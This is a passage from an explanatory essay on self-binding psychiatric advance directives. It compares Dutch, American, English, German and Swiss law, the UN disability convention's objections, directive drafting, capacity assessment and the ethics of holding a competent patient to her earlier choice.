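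For an ordinary petition, the prosecutor has four weeks and the judge another three. A self-binding directive cuts the judge's time to three working days but leaves the prosecutor's unchanged, so the procedure can still take more than four weeks. Anna can also lengthen the procedure by announcing, within three days of hearing about it, that she wants to write her own plan for avoiding compulsion. The medical director can then suspend the preparations for two weeks. He may refuse if the harm can't wait, or if an earlier plan of hers failed and little has changed.

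These are maximum periods, and a prosecutor who already has the directive might act much faster. But four weeks is a long time in mania, when Anna could lose her savings in an afternoon.

Under a faster procedure, the mayor can order temporary compulsory care after a psychiatrist has reported, but only if serious harm is imminent and the situation is too grave to wait for a judge. Anna could qualify without having signed anything, and she wrote her directive so that her family would not have to wait until things were that bad.

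The government has drafted a remedy, a separate procedure for self-binding directives. It appears in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, a consolidated text published with a bill that was out for consultation in 2025. The care manager would go straight to the medical director, and the prosecutor would have to decide "as soon as possible", with no four-week allowance. Once the prosecutor had petitioned the judge, the care manager could begin the compulsory care before the ruling.

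This last power would save three working days at most. Any larger gain would have to come from quicker preparation, and how soon "as soon as possible" is depends on the people doing it. The bill also keeps the ordinary criteria for compulsory care, so it would bring Anna's admission forward without lowering the threshold for it. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned, while the Bopz was still in force, that too many detailed rules would threaten the power self-binding was meant to give patients. The Wvggz rather bears this out, although the rules are hard to criticise one by one, since most people would want an independent psychiatrist and a judge involved before the state locks someone up.

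### Washington, Oregon and Minnesota

Several American states let a patient make a directive that she cannot revoke once she has lost capacity, and they do it without a court procedure.

Washington's 2003 statute, chapter 71.32 of the state code, comes closest to a Ulysses contract. When Anna writes her directive, she chooses whether she can revoke it while incapacitated. She can also consent to up to fourteen days in hospital. If she gives up the power to revoke and later refuses admission, a hospital clinician must examine her and, together with a second professional, find that she lacks capacity. The clinician must also record that she needs inpatient care and that nothing less restrictive will do. Any agent she has appointed to make decisions for her must consent. She doesn't have to be dangerous, and no judge takes part unless she asks a court to release her.

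So far this is what Anna wants. But under the same statute, a patient who says she wants to be discharged and also does something to show it must be discharged, and nobody may restrain her to prevent it. Staff who want to keep her can't rely on the directive and have to use the ordinary law on civil commitment, with its ordinary criteria. The directive may still be useful, because many people who object to being admitted to hospital will stay once they are inside.

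Oregon's declaration for mental health treatment covers psychiatric drugs, electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) and a hospital stay of up to seventeen days. It lapses after three years unless the patient has become incapable by then. Two doctors or a court decide whether she is incapable, and she cannot revoke the declaration while she is. Minnesota's declaration lets a patient consent to or refuse what the statute calls intrusive treatment, chiefly ECT and antipsychotic drugs. She can revoke it only while competent.

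All three states let doctors decline to follow a directive in some cases. In Washington, for example, they need not follow an instruction that would breach the law or accepted standards of care, or one for treatment that isn't available to them. Civil commitment also takes priority over the directive in some circumstances, so the state can often override a patient's advance refusal. One patient in Vermont challenged such a law.

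### Why a refusal is easier to protect

Nancy Hargrave, who had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, signed a durable power of attorney for health care in 1999. In it she refused all antipsychotic drugs and ECT, and named someone to decide for her if she lost capacity. Under a 1998 Vermont statute, however, the state could ask a court for permission to medicate committed patients despite such a document. The court could set the patient's instructions aside only after they had been followed for 45 days, and only if the patient had not improved significantly.

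In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the statute violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Vermont had offered all its residents a way to control their future treatment and then made it less secure for people with mental illness. The state argued that committed patients were dangerous, but the court pointed out that people could be committed for being a danger only to themselves, so commitment did not show that a patient threatened others.

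This was an important victory for psychiatric advance directives, but it does little for Ulysses contracts. Hargrave asked to be left alone, so doctors could comply by doing nothing. Anna asks them to restrain her and lock her in, which requires legal authority, a bed and staff. In the ordinary case the court had in mind, a patient refuses drugs both in advance and during the crisis, so there is no conflict to resolve, whereas Anna's earlier and later wishes contradict each other.

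The court's reasoning was about equality, which would not have helped Anna either. If no patient can order her own compulsory treatment, a psychiatric patient who can't do so is no worse off than anyone else. Vermont later changed that with its 2005 law on advance directives, which lets a patient with any illness authorise her agent to approve specified treatment over her later objections, once she has lost capacity. To include the clause, the patient needs the written support of her clinician and an explanation from an independent person, such as a lawyer.

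### England and Wales: informing without binding

English law has the same imbalance between refusals and requests. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult with capacity can make a binding advance decision to refuse medical treatment, but not a binding request for it. If doctors detain her under the Mental Health Act 1983, they can treat her mental disorder despite her refusal, although refusals of ECT have special protection.

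Parliament amended the 1983 Act in October 2025 through the Mental Health Act 2025. Under the new Act, health bodies will have to tell suitable patients about advance choice documents and help them write one. Clinicians will have to consider what the patient wrote when deciding on treatment. An advance refusal of medication will also become harder to override, since doctors will need a compelling reason and a second opinion.

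Very little of this took effect when the Act passed. The duties concerning advance choice documents need further regulations to bring them into force, and ministers expected to take about ten years to bring in the whole Act.

An advance choice document may request compulsory admission, but nobody has to grant the request. Two doctors and an approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, must agree that detention is necessary and lawful. Parliament gave them that decision, and Anna can't make it for them in advance. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patient from a South London project, says that a self-binding directive should "inform but not fetter" such decision-makers.

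Their model works within the limits of the existing law. The patient uses an advance statement under the 2005 Act to ask for an assessment under the 1983 Act when particular signs appear. She also describes how she behaves when she has lost capacity and what tends to happen if she isn't admitted. This can bring the assessors sooner and give them better information, but she stays at home if they find that she doesn't meet the criteria.

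The 2025 Act may make that outcome more likely. Once its new criteria apply, assessors will have to find a risk of serious harm to someone's health or safety, and consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would come. Dutch law counts financial ruin as serious harm in itself, but an English patient in Anna's position would have to show that losing her savings endangered her health. So the Act will help patients to write down their wishes, but by limiting detention, as some reformers wanted, it will also make Anna's wish harder to grant.

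### Germany and Switzerland

German law gives refusals more weight than any of the other laws do. Since 2009, advance directives have had the same force for mental and physical illness. As Gloeckler and colleagues explain, if Anna has validly refused a drug in advance, doctors may not give it to her by force, even when they have committed her to hospital and the drug would clearly help. But she cannot use a directive to prevent a commitment that protects other people.

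She can also consent to treatment in advance, which helps because involuntary treatment in Germany must be compatible with the patient's directive. But if she resists, the other criteria still apply. According to Scholten and colleagues, German patients therefore cannot instruct professionals to treat them involuntarily under conditions of their own choosing. There is also no formal requirement for revoking a directive. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense where directives are mainly used to refuse treatment, since revoking one only makes help available again. Revoking a self-binding directive, however, can take away help the patient had arranged for herself.

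Scholten and colleagues found that German professionals were more concerned than their Dutch and British colleagues about losing the flexibility to treat patients well. The researchers suggest that this is because German law protects refusals so strongly that professionals may not override a directive for the patient's own good.

Switzerland leaves much more to doctors. Advance directives have been binding there since 2013, but once a patient has been committed involuntarily, doctors need only take her psychiatric instructions into account. She can consent in advance to coercive measures, but doctors can decide not to use them.

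### The objection from the United Nations

All these laws rely on two things that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects. The Committee's experts monitor the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified. The Committee's interpretations carry authority but do not bind courts.

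Article 12 of the Convention gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the right to have their decisions recognised in law. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the Committee argues that states violate this right when they let an assessor decide that someone's mind works too badly for her decisions to count. In its view, such tests are applied mainly to disabled people and are supposed to measure the inner workings of the mind, which nobody can do accurately. It says states should support people in making decisions instead of deciding for them. The Committee also regards psychiatric detention and treatment without consent as violations of the Convention.

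The same General Comment says, however, that everyone should be able to state her wishes in advance and decide for herself when her directive takes effect, with no assessment of her capacity. Taken alone, that would allow Anna to have her directive take effect "when I sleep three hours a night for a week". It would even allow a capacity-insensitive directive. But if she then refuses treatment, the ban on forced treatment applies and the team has to leave.

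Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues replied in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2019) that the Committee's reading makes directives ineffective in the very situations where patients would benefit most from them. If a current preference always overrides a directive, the directive can operate only when the patient agrees with it or expresses no preference. Scholten and colleagues read the Convention more flexibly, as supporting advance instructions that override current preferences. They would keep the support that the Committee calls for and add an assessment of competence. Without that assessment, a supporter could announce that the directive expresses what Anna really wants, and nobody could hold him to account.

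The Convention's text leaves room for this. It requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences" but gives no rule for when her will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that "will" refers to a person's lasting commitments and "preferences" to what she wants at the moment. If so, respecting Anna's will could mean following her directive. But that is an interpretation, and the drafters may not have thought about someone like her.

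The reply is convincing about the Committee's inconsistency, since it makes little sense to let Anna choose when her directive takes effect and then let any protest cancel it. It is less convincing as a defence of the laws described here, because the Committee could resolve the inconsistency by giving up its enthusiasm for directives and keeping its ban on force. The Committee's complaint about discrimination also has some substance. A Dutch patient must prove her capacity before she signs or revokes a psychiatric directive, but not before she refuses a blood transfusion in advance.

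Governments have not followed the Committee. When the Netherlands ratified the Convention in 2016, it declared that it understood the treaty to permit compulsory treatment as a last resort, with legal safeguards. The table shows what Anna could expect in each place once she has lost capacity and refuses to go into hospital.

| Jurisdiction | What she can authorise in advance | Who must approve it in the crisis | Can she revoke it then? | Who may depart from it |
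| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Compulsory admission and treatment | A judge, after a report from an independent psychiatrist | No; revocation requires proof of capacity | The judge |
| Washington | Up to 14 days in hospital, and treatment | Two professionals, and her agent if she has one | No, if she chose this; but she can leave | Clinicians, on limited grounds |
| Oregon | Up to 17 days in hospital, and treatment | Two doctors or a court must find her incapable | No | Clinicians, in an emergency or under a commitment |
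| Minnesota | Intrusive treatment, such as ECT | The treating doctor judges whether she can consent | No | Clinicians, within reasonable practice; a court |
| England and Wales | Nothing binding; she can request admission | Two doctors and an approved mental health professional | Her request never binds, so she has nothing to revoke | Those same three people |
| Germany | Consent to treatment, but not compulsion on her own terms | A court, under the ordinary criteria | There is no formal bar | Nobody, if she validly refused a treatment |

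## Writing the directive and recognising when it applies

Even where the law gives Anna's directive some force, it will get her into hospital at the right time only if she has clearly described when that is, staff can find it, and someone judges her condition correctly. A mistake at any of these steps could leave her at home while she loses her savings, or put her on a locked ward when she doesn't need to be there.

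### Before Anna signs

Only some people who have been manic are good candidates for a directive. Scholten's *Empfehlungen für die Implementierung von Odysseus-Verfügungen aus einer internationalen Perspektive* presents recommendations that researchers, clinicians and people with lived experience from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK agreed on. The recommendations are aimed at people whose capacity fluctuates, who tend to refuse hospital in a crisis and whose symptoms remit between crises. These people should also have good insight into their illness and some experience of compulsory treatment. Someone recovering from her first episode has no pattern to describe yet. Anna has had two episodes, and we can suppose that the second ended in a compulsory admission, so she knows what she would be authorising.

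Anna's psychiatrist should begin with the alternatives. Anna could agree a joint crisis plan, arrange daily visits at home when the first signs appear, or protect the money directly. Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2020), in *The PACT advance decision-making template*, held focus groups with patients, relatives and professionals in England to design a form for advance decisions. One professional described a man whose bank card goes to his mother once he spends a certain amount within a certain time. If handing over her card were enough for Anna, she wouldn't need to authorise anyone to lock her up, though it would not save her job.

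She also has to know how the directive could fail. Staff may override a refusal she would later stand by. They may never see the directive, or read it and have no bed available. Some psychiatrists in the focus groups feared that raising a patient's hopes and then disappointing her could do more harm than offering nothing. Patients' organisations agreed that the disappointment could be painful, but didn't see it as a reason to withhold directives, provided people get good information about the clinical and legal limits.

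Next, someone assesses whether Anna has the capacity to sign. This is usually straightforward, because people with bipolar disorder can recover capacity fully between episodes, but a written record will help if anyone later claims that she was already ill. The assessor should ask about the arrangement as well as the treatment, and check that Anna can explain that nurses may hold her and that she won't be able to cancel the directive once she lacks capacity. One patient in the PACT groups thought the best time to write a directive was straight after a big crisis, while another preferred to wait until feeling well. Anna could make notes while she remembers the details and sign a few months later, when she is less ashamed.

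Scholten presents recommendations that a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, lead the discussion. Schwarz, Meier-Diedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record*, note that patients with a facilitator are much more likely to finish the document. They also think a patient may speak more openly to someone who has also been through compulsory treatment. Gergel and Owen, by contrast, want the patient and clinician to write the directive together. They are wary of giving a relative or non-clinical advocate a formal role, partly because that person may lack clinical knowledge and partly because a manic patient may turn against them.

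Both sides could accept a facilitator who leads the conversation but does not approve the treatment or decide when the directive applies. The psychiatrist should still attend part of it, because Schwarz and colleagues warn that leaving the discussion to others could alienate patients from their doctors.

A facilitator can also look out for pressure. A psychiatrist in the PACT groups reported that relatives had told patients they would not see their children again if they became ill. A care coordinator described a directive that a patient had written with her mother, which left staff unsure whose wishes it contained. Doctors may pressure patients without meaning to, because a patient who knows they can compel her may agree to whatever they suggest. Quenum discusses "testimonial smothering", in which patients who expect disbelief keep quiet about their experience.

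So the facilitator should see Anna alone at least once, ask who first suggested the directive and what she thinks would happen if she didn't sign, and give her time to reconsider. The PACT form helps a little. It separates the patient's own preferences from the recommendations everyone has agreed, and gives professionals their own box for comments, so a later reader can see whose idea each instruction was.

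### What the text has to settle

A long form helps a patient to think, but emergency department staff won't read it, so the PACT form is a workbook with a single summary page at the end. Its designers also dropped the name "self-binding directive" because participants found it misleading. German researchers built a template for psychiatric advance directives from two systematic reviews and revised it after focus groups, according to *Establishing a peer advisory board in a mental health ethics research group*. Testing forms on the people who will use them is sensible, but only three of the ten patients in the PACT focus groups had been detained, so the form may not cover everything that matters to someone on a locked ward.

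Warning signs are the hardest part to write. Gergel and Owen criticise a directive from the Netherlands, under the old law, that authorised six weeks of detention and treatment if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, so many healthy people would have met the threshold. A patient in the PACT groups pointed out that drinking, sleeping badly and quarrelling are things "all the normal people do", but that in some patients they lead to running naked through the streets. Anna therefore has to say how many signs must appear, over how many days, and who must have seen them. She should also say how each sign differs from her usual behaviour.

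Anna then lists the treatments she wants and those she refuses, with reasons. One patient told the PACT researchers that she accepts the antipsychotic olanzapine early in a crisis but would refuse it later, because she reads about "sudden unexplained death" in the leaflet and thinks that people don't have her interests at heart. If she writes this down, staff will recognise the refusal when it comes. Reasons also help staff check whether an advance refusal still applies. Very detailed instructions can reduce the flexibility that German professionals worried about losing, so Anna should name a second choice and someone to consult.

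The directive needs both a maximum duration and conditions for stopping earlier. With only a maximum, staff might treat three weeks as the agreed length of stay and keep Anna for all of it, even though she had recovered in ten days. Gergel and Owen would let such terms influence the doctors and the tribunal without binding them. That seems too weak for the maximum, because a patient who consents to three weeks has not consented to four. Doctors who want to keep the patient longer should have to justify it under the ordinary law.

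Choosing contacts can be complicated because patients often turn against the people closest to them. A professional in the PACT groups thought it would help if a patient could write that staff may ring her relative even if she accuses him of poisoning her or abusing her as a child. That permission is useful, but an instruction to ignore the accusation would be dangerous, because people with mental illness are sometimes telling the truth about abuse. Anna can name a second contact in case she accuses the first, and list anyone staff should not contact.

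Finally, a biographical passage helps strangers to interpret the rest of the directive. Without one, a doctor who has never met Anna can't tell whether being loud and generous is a symptom or just what she is like. Stephenson and colleagues recommend including one in their systematic review, partly to address the worry about which self the directive represents.

### A sample directive

This is a short, invented directive of the capacity-sensitive kind. It does not follow any particular country's law.

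> I have had two manic episodes. Each time I felt wonderful for about two weeks before anyone could get me to a doctor, and by then I had spent my savings. I also lost a job I loved. When I am well I talk a lot, give big parties and argue about politics, so please don't take those as signs of illness. I am careful with money because I want to stop renting one day.
>
> 1. **Warning signs.** Assess me within a day if my sister or my nurse reports that I have slept less than four hours a night for three nights without feeling tired, and that in the same week I have done at least two of these things: talked so fast that my sister couldn't interrupt; promised more than a month's pay to a plan I hadn't heard of a month ago; stopped my tablets; rung old acquaintances after midnight.
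> 2. **How I lose capacity.** When I am well, I can tell you what might go wrong with my plans. When I am manic, I say that nothing can, and that people who disagree are jealous. I can still explain what mania is, but I insist that this time is different. Ask me what happened last time and why it won't happen again. If I give you a reason that you can check, then check it, because I may be right.
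> 3. **What to do.** First offer me daily visits at home and ask me to give my sister my bank card. If I refuse, or if this isn't working, and an assessor finds that I lack capacity, take me to hospital even if I object.
> 4. **Treatment.** Give me olanzapine, which worked both times. I refuse haloperidol, because it gave me painful muscle spasms. If olanzapine fails, ask my psychiatrist what to try next.
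> 5. **Time limit.** This directive allows you to keep me for 21 days at most. Let me go sooner if I regain capacity.
> 6. **Contacts.** Ring my sister, even if I say she is against me. If I say she has hurt me, take it seriously and ring my friend Daniel instead. Don't ring my employer.
> 7. **Changes.** I can change or cancel this whenever I have capacity. It ends two years from today, or when I regain capacity if I lack it on that day. Meet me within two months of any admission to go through it again.
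>
> *Signed by Anna, her psychiatrist, her sister and the facilitator. An independent doctor has attached a note on Anna's capacity to sign.*

Anna's sister has a lot of power under this directive. She can report the signs, she may hold the bank card, and she is the first person the hospital rings. As a safeguard, her report only leads to an assessment. Even if she is mistaken, or has quarrelled with Anna over money, a doctor still has to examine Anna before anyone can act.

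### Where to keep it

None of this helps if the directive is in a drawer when the police bring Anna to an unfamiliar hospital at night. Schwarz and colleagues write that emergency staff often don't know whether a patient has a directive, the patient may be unable to tell them, and the hospital's computer shows no alert. If the patient has updated the directive, the family doctor may have one version and the ward another. They quote a 2001 American study that compared writing a directive without a computerised system to throwing a cry for help into the ocean in a bottle.

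The PACT form includes an "access plan", in which the patient decides who will hold copies and permits professionals to read and use the document. Anna might give copies to her sister, her family doctor and the local hospital, and carry a card saying where to find the full text. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but she would have to replace every copy whenever she changed the directive, and a hospital in another town won't have one.

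A digital directive would deal with both problems. Everyone would read the same current version, any authorised hospital could open it, and the system could notify people of changes and record the name of each reader. Several pilots have tried parts of this:

- In the United States, a government-funded app from 2020 takes patients through the drafting step by step, allows for differences in state law, and lets them share the result as a QR code. Anyone who gets hold of the code can read the document.
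- A German pilot gives access to people whom the patient has authorised, and to staff at the psychiatric hospital that serves her area.
- In England, the National Health Service and a start-up called Thalamos are testing a version that different providers' record systems can exchange.

Schwarz and colleagues found no scientific evaluations of the American app, so it is too early to say whether such tools get directives read in a crisis. The German arrangement could also fail patients with mania. Travelling is one of P's warning signs, and a patient who has travelled may turn up at a hospital that cannot open her directive.

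People with serious mental illness are less likely than others to have a computer, a modern phone or the skills to keep an online directive current, but a facilitator can enter the directive for them and print a copy. Better software cannot supply a bed, clarify a vague instruction, give a directive legal force or ensure that staff who have read it follow it.

If Anna can edit her directive on her phone, she can also delete it on the third night of an episode. Schwarz and colleagues raise this problem and leave it open. Locking the document would stop her, but it would also stop her from recording a real change of mind in April. As a compromise, the system could save every change with the date, keep the previous version visible and alert her nurse, who would ring her within a day or two. If she has capacity, the change stands from the moment she made it; otherwise, the older text applies.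 This plan depends on the nurse making the call, which is probably its weakest part in many services.

### Anna's own account of losing capacity

The second clause of Anna's directive follows Gergel and Owen, who argue that assessors should use the patient's own description of how she loses capacity. Under their proposal, when the warning signs appear, the team first offers Anna the treatment in her directive. If she refuses or avoids it, assessors examine her capacity immediately and must take her description into account. Washington and Pennsylvania already let patients list such indicators in a directive.

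A standard assessment looks at how Anna makes the decision today, and in the early stages of mania she may do rather well. She can repeat what the doctor has told her about the illness, and explain that money is there to be used and that a hospital stay would make her miss the opening of the restaurant. These views are consistent with each other. Gergel and Owen point out that a person's beliefs and values can be consistent with each other at one moment but inconsistent with those the person has held for years. An assessor who meets Anna for the first time can see only whether her present views fit together.

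He can compare how she is now with her description. He asks what could go wrong with the restaurant, as she suggested, and she replies that nothing can and that her sister is jealous. Her reply is directly relevant to the legal test because it is evidence that she can't weigh the risks or apply what she knows about mania to herself. The PACT researchers added a similar component to their form because participants expected capacity in an early crisis to be complex and open to dispute. A professional in their groups thought it would give assessors valid reasons to set aside some of the statements that make a patient appear to have capacity.

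That is also how someone could misuse it. Another professional praised a directive in which a patient had written, "I will say and do anything to avoid admission, so just ignore me". It apparently worked very well for him. But if assessors took the sentence literally, nothing he said could show that he had capacity, and they would no longer be assessing him.

A hurried assessor might also treat the description as a checklist and conclude that Anna lacks capacity because she is calling people jealous. Her directive would then override her even if she could still decide, which she never agreed to. And if a departure from long-held values counts as evidence of illness, a patient who has sincerely changed her values will look ill. So Anna also states in her clause what would count in her favour. The assessor should write down her answers and explain in his own words why they show that she can't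 decide, so that someone else can disagree with him.

It is uncertain how reliable all this would be. According to Gergel and Owen, assessors agree very well about capacity when they use a structured method in places where mania is common. But it is easier to agree about patients on a ward than to judge someone at home in the first week, and Scholten and colleagues found concerns about difficulty at that stage in all three countries they compared.

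### When the alarm is false

Suppose Anna moves flat in June. For a week she sleeps three or four hours a night, too excited to feel tired. She spends more than a month's pay on a kitchen and rings two old friends late at night to ask for help with the boxes. Her sister, who remembers last time, reports the signs. When a doctor arrives, Anna is furious, talks very fast and says her sister has always been jealous of her. The doctor concludes that she is manic and lacks capacity. In fact she is well, though tired and angry, and the assessment itself caused some of the behaviour that the doctor took for mania.

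A constructed example shows how common such mistakes could be. The figures are invented because nobody has measured them for self-binding directives. Imagine 100 patients with directives like Anna's, each of whom has just triggered an alarm. Thirty have relapsed and lost capacity, and the other 70 have not. One assessor examines each patient. He recognises 90% of the real relapses (his sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of the other patients (his specificity).

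1. Of the 30 real relapses, he recognises 27 and misses 3.
2. Of the 70 false alarms, he clears 56 and mistakes 14 for relapses.
3. He therefore activates 41 directives, 14 of them wrongly, which is 34%.

So a fairly good assessor is wrong about one in three of the people he sends to hospital. He doesn't make mistakes especially often, but he assesses more than twice as many people who aren't relapsing as people who are.

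If a second, equally accurate assessor examines only the patients the first would admit, and both must agree, she confirms about 24 of the 27 real relapses and about 3 of the 14 mistakes. The table also shows what would happen if two assessors examined everyone and either could activate the directive alone.

| Rule | Directives activated | Activated wrongly | Relapses missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
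| One assessor | 41 | 14 (34%) | 3 |
| Two assessors, both must agree | about 27 | about 3 (10%) | about 6 |
| Two assessors, either is enough | about 55 | about 25 (46%) | fewer than 1 |

Requiring two assessors to agree spares about 11 people a wrongful admission and leaves about 3 more with an untreated relapse, a ratio of roughly four to one. If Anna thinks a missed relapse would be more than four times as bad for her as a wrongful admission, she should prefer one assessor, and otherwise two. A doctor can't work this out for her. She may accept a high risk of wrongful admission if she has savings, a demanding job and a tolerable local ward, but she may not if nurses once held her down and injected her. A missed relapse isn't always a disaster, because ordinary compulsory treatment remains available if she gets much worse.

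The second assessor helps this much only if her errors are independent of the first's. If she reads his notes, hears the same story from the sister and then agrees with him, there will still be 41 activations and 14 mistakes. She should see Anna before reading his conclusion. Even then, both assessors will be relying on Anna's description of herself, so if it is poor they may well make the same mistake.

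Better warning signs would help too. If half of the 100 alarms were real, a single assessor would activate 55 directives, 10 of them (18%) wrongly. This is a good reason for Anna to require the lack of sleep and two further signs. But stricter signs mean some relapses won't trigger an alarm, and these do not appear in the table.

### Review, end date and revision

The three-country recommendations set three conditions for activating a directive: the circumstances it describes have arisen, the patient lacks capacity, and a judge has approved. In their systematic review, Stephenson and colleagues conclude from Dutch experience that there should be an independent review that doesn't get in the way of the intervention. Requiring two assessments before admission could easily delay the intervention if the second doctor isn't available for several days.

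A service could instead admit Anna after one assessment and have an independent doctor examine her within three days. In the constructed example, 14 people would still go to hospital wrongly, but about 11 of them would be home within three days. About 3 people who needed treatment would also go home. Anna could write this into her directive if the law where she lives allows it. It seems a reasonable compromise for someone who mainly fears getting treatment too late, though three days on a locked ward is still a serious wrong to a person who had the right to refuse.

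The reviewer should also check whether the hospital is following the directive. Gergel and Owen would give that task to the tribunal or court that oversees compulsory treatment, and they want someone to be held accountable if the team never used the directive.

The end date guards against Anna putting off a review of her directive. A care coordinator in the PACT groups imagined a patient back on the ward, thinking that she had meant to change part of the form but "never got round to it". If the directive lapses after two years, she has to look at it again. A shorter period would keep it closer to her current wishes, but she would be more likely to forget to renew it and have no directive when she needed one.

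The best time to revise the directive is after an episode, which tests what Anna wrote. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives: an interview study* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), Dutch patients and professionals reported that evaluating the compulsory care and the directive afterwards helped people to complete and use these documents. Schwarz and colleagues want everyone who was central to the compulsory treatment to attend, or at least the hospital team and the patient's usual doctors. They should establish with Anna which sign appeared first, who noticed it, how long the hospital took to respond and whether it respected her refusal of haloperidol. She can then delete a sign that didn't appear this time, such as ringing people after midnight, and add any new one, such as giving away her furniture.

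False alarms deserve the same attention. After the mistake in June, Anna might add to her directive that she sleeps badly whenever she moves house, or ask for a second assessor next time. She might also decide that one wrongful admission is reason enough to cancel the directive.

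## When the person refuses while still competent

Suppose Anna has another episode in the autumn. By the third day she is sleeping three hours a night, has promised two months' pay to a stranger's restaurant and has rung a former colleague at one in the morning. Her sister reports it, and a doctor visits to ask the questions in the directive. Anna talks fast, but she answers them. She says that most new restaurants lose money and that she may never get hers back. She admits she was ill last time, when she insisted that nothing could go wrong, but says she has now read the owner's accounts and would rather risk the money than spend three weeks on that ward. The doctor checks the accounts, which are genuine, and concludes that Anna can still weigh the decision.

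He is right, so her directive does not apply, because it takes effect only when she lacks capacity. He goes home. Ten days later she can no longer say what might go wrong, and her savings are gone.

Many people want a directive precisely for those first days. Matthé Scholten explains in a Ruhr University Bochum announcement (2023) that social and financial damage often comes before a patient is ill enough for compulsory admission. In *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment*, Del Villar and Ryan (2020) describe a fictional patient much like Anna. Mr A works in a bank and sits up at night telling his wife that he will quit and go into business. In his last episode, he went on to spend thousands of dollars and kiss a colleague. Yet the directive they write for him covers only refusals made without capacity, so it may not help during those first nights.

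Anna could add to her directive that she should be taken to hospital when the signs appear, even if a doctor finds that she has capacity. Her directive would then be capacity-insensitive, and if she refused while competent, the doctor would face two competent decisions that conflict. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the crew can tell which Ulysses to trust. Doctors usually follow the decision made with capacity, but that doesn't resolve the conflict here because Anna had capacity when she made each decision.

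### The case for holding her to it

The philosopher John Davis took up this problem in 2008, in an article on enforcing a Ulysses contract when Ulysses is competent to refuse. Unlike a defender of precedent autonomy, he looks forward from the refusal:

1. Respecting Anna's autonomy means letting her shape her circumstances over time, as well as giving her what she wants today.
2. She will live with the results of the doctor's decision long after the episode ends.
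3. She wrote the directive to shape that period of her life.
4. So by enforcing it the doctor respects her autonomy, even though her refusal is competent.

This explains why her wish on day three isn't the only one that matters. But investing in a restaurant is also an attempt to shape the next few years, so Davis needs a reason to prefer the earlier attempt.

In 2003, Ryan Spellecy used Michael Bratman's theory of planning to defend enforcing such directives. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) summarises the theory. Plans, unlike desires, have inertia, meaning that they are supposed to stay in place when a strong desire comes along. Someone who drops her plan merely because the desire is strong shows weakness of will. She has genuinely changed her mind only if she has rationally reconsidered the plan. On this view, the directive protects Anna's plan against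 a lapse, and a doctor who enforces it is not substituting his own goals for hers.

Weakness of will fits mania poorly, as Gergel and Owen objected, and it is also very common. A man who planned to lose weight but orders a pudding has the same fault, and nobody may forcibly stop him from eating it. Anna may also pass Spellecy's test, because she has compared the risk to her savings with three weeks on the ward, which looks a lot like reconsidering.

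Standing and Lawlor defend enforcement during what they call spiralling, the stage when early symptoms suggest that a relapse is close. They would ask why Anna didn't cancel her directive earlier. They imagine two scenarios for a man called Jack. In the first, he makes an appointment to cancel his contract. In the second, he announces that he has changed his mind after the police have arrested him and a friend has reported that he stopped his medication. Only the appointment looks like a genuine change of mind. The contrast is useful, but someone who changed her mind in April and told nobody falls between the two cases.

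Standing and Lawlor also argue that competence comes in degrees, like skill on the guitar. Anna may pass the test on day three and still be less competent than on the day she signed. They suggest following the decision she made when she was more competent, but that rule is too strong. A man who calmly agrees to an operation and then, frightened, calls it off that morning may well be less competent than when he agreed, and the surgeon must still stop. Their more modest suggestion is to require a higher level of competence from a patient who refuses something she asked for in a contract.

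In Standing and Lawlor's version of Homer's story, Ulysses sails alone and only a controller on shore can release him, by radio. Ulysses argues that the deaths of earlier sailors prove only that the trip is very risky, and that he wants to be the first man to live with the Sirens. He might pass a capacity test. Standing and Lawlor think that anyone who would release him holds the extreme position, and they seem right about Ulysses. But the controller can see on a map that he is within range of a song nobody resists. Anna's doctor has no equally reliable evidence, since moving house caused the same signs in June.

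A doctor who stays away might say that he is only allowing harm, whereas dragging Anna to hospital would be doing harm. Standing and Lawlor reply that allowing harm can sometimes be just as bad, as when a father lets his baby starve instead of smothering it. A doctor also has a duty of care, and Anna asked for his help because she foresaw this situation. They admit that the comparison alone produces a stalemate, so they need their other arguments to settle the question. But the baby never refused food, and a doctor's duty to treat normally gives way when a competent patient refuses, so the comparison holds only if we already assume that Anna's refusal doesn't count.

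Addiction fits the argument from weakness of will better, because people with addictions usually keep their capacity and often regret what they are doing while they do it. Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Making a Clean Break* (2008) that Ulysses contracts are important where self-destructive behaviour comes from certain problematic patterns of preference. For instance, a smoker may prefer each evening to have one more cigarette, since a single one makes almost no difference, but also prefer stopping today to smoking for thirty years. If he acts on the first preference every evening, he ends up smoking for thirty years, the result he likes least. Letting someone else stop him serves a preference he still has, so the case for the contract need not depend on his having been wiser when he signed it.

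Most Ulysses contracts assume that people think clearly when they sign and will not when the contract is enforced. Bell objects in *Thwarting the diseased will* that these contracts split an addicted person into a rational present self and an irrational future self, and so reproduce one particular picture of addiction. The same worry arises for Anna on day three, because she made a careful case and a directive that applies regardless of capacity requires the doctor to ignore it.

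### Barring oneself from a casino

Some people already bind their competent future selves in this way. In Great Britain, a gambler can sign an agreement that excludes her from casinos for at least six months. The Gambling Commission's licence conditions require casinos to run these schemes, and staff must refuse to serve her or ask her to leave. She cannot cancel during the period, and if she asks to gamble again when it ends, she has to wait one more day. Missouri's scheme originally excluded people for life, but now lets them apply to come off the list after five years. Anyone on the list who enters a casino there can be charged with trespassing.

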